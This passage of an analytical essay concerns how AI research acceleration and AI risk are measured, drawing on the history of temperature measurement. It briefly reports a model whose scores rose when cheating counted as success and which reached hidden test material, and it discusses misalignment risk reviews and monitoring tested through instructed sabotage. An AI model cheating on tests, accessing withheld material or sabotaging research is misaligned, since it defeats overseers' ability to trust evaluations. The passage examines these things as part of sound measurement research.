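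Both inputs are uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate of the overall acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analyses the benchmarks. If AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration in each case, its effect could range from 1.1 to 2.5 times. Including other developers' models lowers METR's estimate to 1.4 times. METR suggests that either the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models or the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. In the first case, the acceleration would be smaller than it looks.

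Outsiders cannot easily choose between these figures. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its Mythos model was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend, but only METR and Anthropic have seen the full data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers.

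This one report still had a large effect. Lifland and colleagues call it the biggest single reason they now expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. Previously, even the most bullish of them gave only even odds of this happening before 2029. They also call for a pause or a substantial slowdown. The evidence may well justify such a large change, but it is uncomfortable that so much depends on one partly redacted assessment of one company.

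### How can the headlines disagree?

A newspaper could use these figures to report that AI now chooses experiments better than experts, or that people still have to work on nearly nine in ten code changes, and both reports could be true of the same laboratory.

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours: 30 writing code, 30 planning and interpreting, and 40 waiting for experiments to run. AI then makes the coding six times as fast. The project now takes 75 hours, so research is only a third faster. If AI also picks experiments so well that the team needs half as many, the waiting falls to 20 hours and the project takes 55, which makes research 1.8 times its original speed. A person could still check every code change in each case.

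In this example, the code-change figure stays the same, a measure of coding speed shows a sixfold gain, and a measure of overall progress shows a 1.3-fold or 1.8-fold gain. The example also shows why Lifland and colleagues insist that a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress is a much larger gain than making staff 1.7 times as productive. If the choice of experiments did not improve, making all 60 hours of human work 1.7 times as fast would speed up the project by only a third, because the experiments would still take 40 hours.

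Estimates of the productivity gain from Anthropic's Mythos vary in the same way. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines a staff survey that suggested a fourfold gain. In July, METR (2026) used staff code output to estimate a gain of 2.3 to 2.7 times for individual researchers, under one set of assumptions. Anthropic put the gain for its research and development as a whole at "well short of" twofold.

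METR does not regard these last two figures as contradictory. It also says the amount of code could overstate the benefit, because AI may write longer code for the same job, or researchers may use it for minor programs that they would not have written before and that are worth a fraction as much as their usual work. In a survey of AI users published in May, METR (2026) therefore asked separately about speed and value. Someone who uses AI to make 20 charts in the time one used to take is working much faster, but may have gained little value if the team needed only two.

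Redwood Research wanted Anthropic to explain the fourfold figure, starting with what the company had asked its staff and how long they had spent answering. It also asked the company to state its own view precisely. An agreed definition would have made most of these questions unnecessary.

### Developers choose their own measures

The best argument against waiting is that, without an agreed measure, the companies with the most at stake decide what to count. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had met its goal of having an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

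OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and made the measurements. In the same document, it reported that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. This fits OpenAI's definition, since an intern works under direction, but with a stricter definition OpenAI might have announced the opposite. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded and left out those with an uncertain outcome, which could make the success rates look better or worse than they were.

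Anthropic faces a harder version of this problem because its safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

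METR's central estimate of 1.9 is just below the threshold of twice the earlier pace, and its confidence interval extends well above and below. Anthropic wrote in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concludes from the public report that Anthropic has already crossed it. An official who preferred the estimate with other developers' models, 1.4, could reasonably conclude that Anthropic was still some distance below it.

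Anthropic has published both a definition and a threshold, so the dispute is about how to measure whether a model has crossed it. This also affects judgements about the past. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. An early warning is much less useful if people can confirm it only months later.

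An unscrupulous company could exploit the lack of an agreed metric, for example by changing its index after a bad quarter, and outsiders would struggle to prove it. The evidence above doesn't show that either company picked a flattering measure. Anthropic told investors that it was close to a threshold it might have preferred to avoid, and it let METR examine data that no law required it to share.

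Waiting can also make evidence unavailable. METR has tried to measure how AI affects software developers' speed by timing their work with and without it. In February, METR (2026) reported that its second study was missing the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, so its estimate of the effect was probably too low. Lower pay may have contributed, since the study offered $50 an hour and the first had offered $150, but METR thinks the main reason was that developers expected more from AI. The problem will get worse as those expectations grow. Researchers who decide in 2028 that they need a baseline without AI may find few people willing to work without it.

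### Agreeing that a risk is low

A shared verdict can also hide a lack of agreement. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses whether misaligned models could cause a catastrophe and rates the risk "low". Its argument has eight main claims, which cover what the models could do in secret, how likely they are to be misaligned, and whether safeguards would limit the harm.

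Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

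The reasons matter because they lead to different predictions about the next model. In the invented example below, two assessors agree about today's risk but disagree about all the factors behind it.

| | First assessor | Second assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model would try to cause a catastrophe | 10% | 1% |
| Chance that it would be capable of one | 1% | 50% |
| Chance that safeguards would fail to stop it | 50% | 10% |
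| Risk today (the three multiplied together) | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Risk from a new model that is certainly capable | 5% | 0.1% |

Both assessors could sign a statement that the risk is low. After one improvement in capability, the first assessor's estimate of that risk would be 50 times the second's. Like the first assessor's position, METR's relies mainly on limited capability, and capability is increasing quickly.

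An agreed measure would probably not have changed the verdict in August, but it would have required Anthropic and METR to say how likely a catastrophe has to be, and over what period, before the risk no longer counts as low. It could also have required separate results for capability, training and safeguards, which would have shown readers where METR and Anthropic differed.

Safeguards are the easiest of these to test in a standard way. *Comprehension Audits* proposes *oversight red-teaming*, in which a company instructs an AI system to sabotage research and checks whether its normal monitoring catches the sabotage. If Anthropic's monitoring had caught, say, 60 of 100 such attempts, that number would have helped outsiders judge the safeguards. Instead, METR saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public report, and these led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence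 suggested. An outsider who read only the public version could have been too confident in the monitoring.

The review is limited evidence about Anthropic's practice. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

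### Are several measures better than one?

Someone who distrusts a common metric could accept nearly all of this and still prefer the present variety of metrics. A single speed-up figure would hide the difference between 79 and 25 per cent in OpenAI's figures, which is a useful indication of which work still needs close supervision. It would also hide the gap between fast coding and slower overall progress, which suggests that something else, such as computing power, is limiting research.

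Companies could also game a common metric. Suppose a regulator restricted any company in which fewer than half of code changes needed a person's approval. A company could comply by making engineers click "approve" on changes they had not read, and oversight would get worse even though the metric stayed within the limit.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives a related reason for patience. Cotra thinks the industry will probably need shared technical standards for the risk of losing control of AI, but lacks the shared understanding to write them. Companies' claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify, and good scores on alignment benchmarks may only show that training taught the models to game them. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of their evidence first, so that other scientists can form their own views.

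These arguments are strong against a single number but weaker against a common set of measures. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set that includes the share of research spending that goes on capital instead of labour, how researchers divide their time, and incidents in which AI systems subvert their instructions or oversight. It recommends that companies and independent groups start tracking these measures, and that governments support them. OpenAI supports something similar in principle, since it thinks companies should have a duty to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

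If every company reported the same ten quantities, readers could compare companies and would still have a variety of measures. METR showed that some comparison is practical when it assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one pilot exercise for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

A common set of metrics would not settle when to act. *Comprehension Audits* argues that it is hard to know what value of any such metric indicates excessive risk, and that some of the proposed measures would reveal a problem only after it had occurred. Governments could require the measures now and debate thresholds later, but until they agreed on thresholds, they would have better information without a rule for when to act on it.

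To test whether one number would be enough, a few companies could report the same set of measures for a year. A single index would lose little if the measures rose and fell together, but it would hide the most important fact if coding speed doubled while overall progress stayed flat. Researchers could also check which measures from late 2026 best predicted how much models improved in 2027.

The case for making a common set compulsory depends more on which measures companies drop, and when. Outsiders could track this by recording every measure a company publishes and when it stops. There would be less reason for compulsion if companies mostly dropped measures that had become uninformative, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. If they tended to drop measures shortly before crossing their own thresholds, letting them choose would be causing harm.

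## How can a first measure be justified when there is nothing to check it against?

If companies and governments cannot wait for a perfect metric, somebody has to start using an imperfect one and defend it. People usually defend a new instrument by showing that it agrees with an older one they already trust. A first measure has no trusted predecessor, and agreement with another untested measure proves little.

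Researchers often check a new measure against a standard that has not itself been tested. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) reviewed studies that used language models for measurement and found that researchers most often compared the results with a "gold standard". In seven papers, this standard came from existing software, and in five of those the researchers did not test whether the software suited the task. If the model and the software agree, both may be wrong in the same way.

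An evaluator wants to know a quantity *X*, such as a model's ability to reason, but can observe only *Y*, such as a benchmark score. Inferring *X* from *Y* requires a rule, *X* = *f*(*Y*). To test the rule, the evaluator needs known values of both, but nobody can know *X* without an instrument that already measures it. The philosopher Hasok Chang calls this the *problem of nomic measurement* ("nomic" means relating to laws). Chang's book *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how physicists encountered and overcame this problem when they built thermometers.

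### How temperature became measurable

A thermometer with a numbered scale needs *fixed points*, events that always happen at the same temperature. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each instrument maker kept private standards. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of course notes on Chang's book, lists 22 early choices of fixed points, including melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water a hand could endure. People needed a reliable thermometer to check whether any of these was fixed, but they could not make one without fixed points.

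When the Royal Society set up a committee on thermometers in 1776, even the best thermometers gave readings several degrees Fahrenheit apart for the boiling point of water, a promising candidate for a fixed point, as Granados Mateo recounts in *How scientists made temperature measurable*. Air pressure explained part of the difference. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, found that dissolved air also mattered. He spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the air, and the water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled.

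Henry Cavendish advised putting the thermometer in the steam, whose temperature was much steadier than that of the boiling water. Later experiments showed that even the steam's steadiness depends on dust in the air. The fixed point therefore came with instructions about pressure, vessels and where to hold the thermometer, much as a benchmark score depends on the prompts and the number of attempts.

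Fixed points did not settle how to measure the temperatures between them. Thermometers filled with different liquids agreed at 0 and 100 degrees because their makers had calibrated them to those points, but they disagreed elsewhere.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

De Luc tried to choose between the liquids by mixing hot and cold water, calculating the mixture's temperature and comparing it with each thermometer's reading. Where the calculation gave 40, on a scale with boiling water at 80, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. Mercury came closest, but the calculation assumed that water always needs the same amount of heat to warm by one degree. The chemist John Dalton considered such mixtures of little use until somebody had established whether this was true, which itself required a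 trustworthy thermometer.

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault set a more modest test, called *comparability*, which asked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers failed. According to NYU's notes, when an air thermometer showed 350°C, mercury in one kind of glass showed 360.5°C and in another 354°C. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other.

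Regnault's test assumes only that a thing cannot have two temperatures at once, so it needs no theory of heat. It gave physicists a good reason to stop using mercury thermometers at high temperatures, but it did not prove that air thermometers were right, because instruments of the same kind can all agree on a wrong answer.

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a scale that did not depend on any particular substance. In 1854 he defined temperature by means of a perfect heat engine, which exists only in theory. If the engine takes in heat *Q*₁ at temperature *T*₁ and gives out heat *Q*₂ at temperature *T*₂, then

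*T*₁/*T*₂ = *Q*₁/*Q*₂

Nobody can build a perfect engine, so the definition alone gave no way to measure temperature. Thomson and James Joule used experiments on real gases to calculate how far an air thermometer departs from the new scale. The difference was about 0.03 degrees at 20°C and 0.4 degrees at 300°C. Regnault had chosen the air thermometer without a theory, and its readings were very close to the scale later defined by theory.

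Even the correction was circular. NYU's notes describe a method from 1887 that relates a gas's pressure (*p*) and volume (*v*) to its absolute temperature (*T*):

*pv* = (1 − *φ*)*RT*, where *φ* = 0.001173 × (*p*/*p*₀) × (*T*₀/*T*)³

*R* is a constant, *p*₀ is standard pressure, *T*₀ is the melting point of ice, and *φ* is a small correction for the behaviour of real gases. *T* and *φ* are each needed to calculate the other, so one starts with the uncorrected air-thermometer reading for *T*, calculates *φ*, uses it to correct the thermometer, and repeats.

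At the melting point of ice and standard pressure, the correction *φ* is about 0.12 per cent. If the first value of *T* is wrong by 1 per cent, *φ* is wrong by about 3 per cent of its own size, so the next value of *T* is wrong by less than 0.004 per cent. A poor first value has little effect here because the correction depends on it only weakly.

### Epistemic iteration

Chang calls this way of working *epistemic iteration*. People adopt an imperfect standard, learn something with it, and use what they learned to correct it.

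The earliest standard for temperature was how hot or cold things felt. But if you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then move both to lukewarm water, one hand feels cool and the other warm. A *thermoscope*, a tube of liquid with no numbers on it, gives a single reading for the same water. People first trusted thermoscopes because they usually matched what people felt, then came to trust them over touch when the two disagreed, because thermoscopes were more consistent. On Chang's account, a later standard must broadly agree with the earlier one but may contradict it in particular cases.

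Expert judgement could provide an initial check on AI evaluations. If a safety test gave its best score to a model that readily explained how to make a bomb, evaluators should reject the test. But they could reasonably trust a test over an expert who gave the same answer different marks on different days.

Iteration can reach a dead end, after which people have to start again from somewhere else. Chang gives alchemy as an example in The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*. He measures progress by gains in qualities such as precision, consistency or scope, not by closeness to the truth, which nobody could check. He acknowledges that some philosophers find this too weak.

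A regulator might raise the more practical objection that much of the justification arrives only after the measure has led to successful corrections. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats validity as a feature of the conclusion someone draws from a score, not of the instrument, so some conclusions could be justified sooner. A thermoscope can show that today is warmer than yesterday, but not by how much. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark results may have the same limit. If so, a new measure could be good enough for choosing the better of two models, but not for a rule that applies when progress doubles in speed.

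### Does the method work for AI?

Some AI researchers think a first measure can be justified even when there is nothing to check it against. *Can we hop in general?* (2024), a study of benchmarks based on a simulated hopping robot, calls the relationship between a benchmark's purpose and its measurable quantities "somewhat circular". It points out that Newton's definition of force served physicists well until they studied atoms, and argues that researchers should be free to publish benchmark research that captures only part of a problem.

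METR's time horizon is probably the best AI example of a measure whose own results helped researchers correct it. In fitting its curve, METR assumed that each doubling of a task's length makes the task harder for AI by the same amount. Like De Luc's assumption about water, this one treated steps as equal without a way to check. Nguyen and Fithian used results on METR's own tasks to show that the assumption does not always hold. Researchers could find the fault in the scale only because METR had built it and published the results.

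Regnault's test is also easy to apply to AI. BLEU failed it because different software gave the same translations different scores. The criteria for images of Kerala's racing boat also failed, because the human and the AI judge disagreed on them. Passing would prove less than failing, because two coding tests built from the same public software could agree perfectly even if both were contaminated.

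Agreement between instruments is stronger evidence when the instruments are very different. *On inventing temperature and the realness of properties*, a post by a member of METR's staff, argues that measures which agree despite their different designs are probably responding to a common cause. The post also expresses doubt that AI capability is as simple as temperature. If one model is better at Python and another at translating Latin, which one is more capable depends on the tasks someone cares about.

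Evaluators could start with tests that psychologists have validated on people. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* warns that such tests can rest on assumptions that are false for AI, which may succeed by memorising or taking shortcuts. It recommends learning from researchers who study animals and babies, since they also test minds unlike those of adult humans.

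Psychologists have also faced this circularity. Luchetti (2024), in *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology*, examines how Gustav Fechner tried to measure sensation in the nineteenth century. Fechner drew on Ernst Weber's finding that the smallest change people notice is a constant fraction of the original stimulus. If the fraction is 2 per cent, someone holding 100 grams needs 2 extra grams to notice a change, and someone holding a kilogram needs 20. Fechner also had to assume that people have much the same physiology. Luchetti considers the result a successful first step in a longer process.

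Fechner could tie a sensation to a weight that everybody could see. Luchetti points out that researchers have no such external standard for many psychological properties and depend on what people report in words. A chatbot's "helpfulness" is more like these properties than like how heavy a weight feels.

Widespread use is not iteration either. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to share some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. In the *dictator game*, the second player has no say. Researchers have used these games so often that the philosopher Francesco Guala called the first a "social thermometer". In *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games*, Jiménez-Buedo (2026) rejects the comparison. Experimenters use the games to study altruism, social norms, sexism and much else, and many never define what the amount given represents. Jiménez-Buedo accepts that some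 circularity is necessary at first, but argues that it is productive only if researchers keep working on the concept.

*Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2023) found that researchers testing conversational systems defined the same terms in different and sometimes incompatible ways. If this continues, they could publish scores for years without getting closer to a shared measure.

### Where AI differs from temperature

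The argument from agreement is weaker for AI benchmarks than for thermometers, because AI developers respond to tests, while mercury expands the same way whether or not anyone is reading the thermometer. Suppose a model gains ten points on each of five benchmarks. Those gains are much weaker evidence of a real improvement if the developer trained the model for all five than if the developer ignored them.

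Evaluators can reply that they can measure this reaction too. If a model scores 80 per cent on public questions and 60 per cent on new ones of equal difficulty, the gap is a rough estimate of how much the public score is inflated. Iteration can therefore continue, but it takes more work, because evaluators need a steady supply of new questions, whereas physicists could keep using boiling water.

Another difference is how quickly the thing being measured can change. Water behaved the same way throughout the almost two centuries between Halley's complaint and the correction of 1887. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that AI systems can change internally in ways nobody directly observes, so two readings may differ even if the instrument works properly.

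Evaluators can partly solve this by keeping old models as fixed points, as Epoch AI did when it used two named models to set the scale of its index. They can also join scales that overlap. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of very hot ovens by how much pieces of clay shrank, and people linked his scale to the ordinary temperature scale using measurements in a range that both methods covered. Epoch AI's index links benchmarks in much the same way.

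These methods work only while the old models remain available in their original form. They are also better for comparing models than for finding out what a score predicts. A two-year study of whether a safety score forecasts real injuries could finish after everyone had stopped using the models it tested.

The comparison with temperature is hardest to defend for concepts that involve value judgements. People could trust a thermoscope over their sense of touch because it was more consistent, but consistency is no reason to trust a program over people about whether a joke demeans them, since the program can be consistently wrong.

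One reply is that even physical scales depend partly on convention. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) notes that many scales and units rest on consensus rather than ground truth. This is true, but the choice of a length for the metre is unfair to nobody, whereas the choice of a definition of fairness can determine who gets a job.

A better reply is that people can revise a definition after using it. Participants in the New York workshops on erasure changed their minds about a notice when they saw more of it. Scientists also kept the word "atom" after they stopped believing that atoms were indivisible. But experiments forced scientists to change their definition, while the workshops relied on the judgement of 23 people, and another 23 might have judged differently. Revising a definition of harm can make it clearer and improve the count of how often the harm occurs,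 but it cannot settle whose judgement the definition should follow.

### What national metrology institutes propose

National metrology institutes maintain their countries' measurement standards and link them to international units such as the metre. In *Do we need a new paradigm when measuring the trustworthiness of AI?*, Bhandari, who works at the UK's institute, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), argues that their usual approach of reporting numbers with a stated uncertainty needs to change for AI. Bhandari wants these numbers to be combined with qualitative evidence, such as assessments of how a system affects people. As a first step, the institutes would agree on which characteristics make AI trustworthy.

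Levene, Adel and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic about numbers in their NPL report, *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems*. They divide trustworthiness into technical principles such as robustness, socio-technical ones such as algorithmic fairness, and social ones such as accountability. They say metrics can help to operationalise the technical and socio-technical principles, but do not extend the claim to the social ones. They treat measurement as part of a continuous cycle, so developers can return to an earlier stage after a poor result.

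Bhandari's order, in which people agree on the characteristics first, is the reverse of what happened with temperature, where people built instruments long before they agreed on what they were measuring. This order gives the people affected a chance to influence the list, but the institutes could end up with characteristics that nobody can measure consistently. Small trials during the discussion would reduce that risk.

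### Keeping a measure open to revision

Iteration is possible only if people are able and willing to change the measure. The simplest aid is a version number. *Geist in the Machine* (2026), a study of AI tutoring, cut its grading criteria from 14 dimensions to eight in version 2.2 and argues that researchers should report the problem behind each such change. A new version can improve a measure, as when METR enlarged its set of tasks and made its estimate for one strong model much less uncertain. But numbering a version does not ensure that people use it, and many translation researchers ignored the standard version of BLEU. Whoever issues a new version should run some of the same models on the old and new versions so that readers can compare the scores.

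Retiring a benchmark can work quickly when an influential user leads the effort, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI acted only after the scores had lost much of their meaning. A rule announced in advance could lead to earlier retirement, for example once the best model solves nearly all of a benchmark's sound questions. METR did something similar when it told readers the task length at which its measurements became unreliable.

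The legal equivalent is a review date, which the AI Act does not set for its computing threshold. A date might have helped, but dates are easy to miss, as the late AI standards show. A review date would have more force if the threshold expired unless the Commission renewed it, though a late renewal could leave a gap in the law.

Other methods help people notice that a measure needs revising. One is reporting several values, which helped with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose time horizon was far longer if cheating counted as success. Reporting only one value would have hidden how much the result depended on the definition of success.

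It is less clear how well hiding test items works. Outsiders cannot easily judge MLCommons' secret prompts because they cannot see them. Secrecy also fails if a model gets access to the hidden material, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in one of METR's tasks.

Regular meta-evaluation finds faults in metrics but does little to change which ones researchers use. BLEU, for example, long remained in use for translation, and *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* found it still in use for conversational systems, although the paper cites evidence against BLEU's validity from as early as 2007. Conferences could give meta-evaluation more influence by requiring authors to report at least one metric that did well in the latest round.

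A more ambitious approach is to fix the definition and leave the choice of instrument open, as physicists eventually did with Thomson's scale. For example, Anthropic defined a threshold for accelerated research, and METR, an outside group, applied that definition using its own method of estimating the pace of progress. But the estimate depended on whose models METR included, so it did not settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

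Fixing a definition too early is also risky. Thomson had proposed a different absolute scale in 1848, which Saslow (2020) describes as logarithmic. It gave about 180 degrees where an air thermometer gave 200. Thomson could replace it six years later because he needed nobody's permission, but a definition written into a law or a contract is much harder to replace. Such a definition therefore needs a version number and a review date, just as the instrument does.
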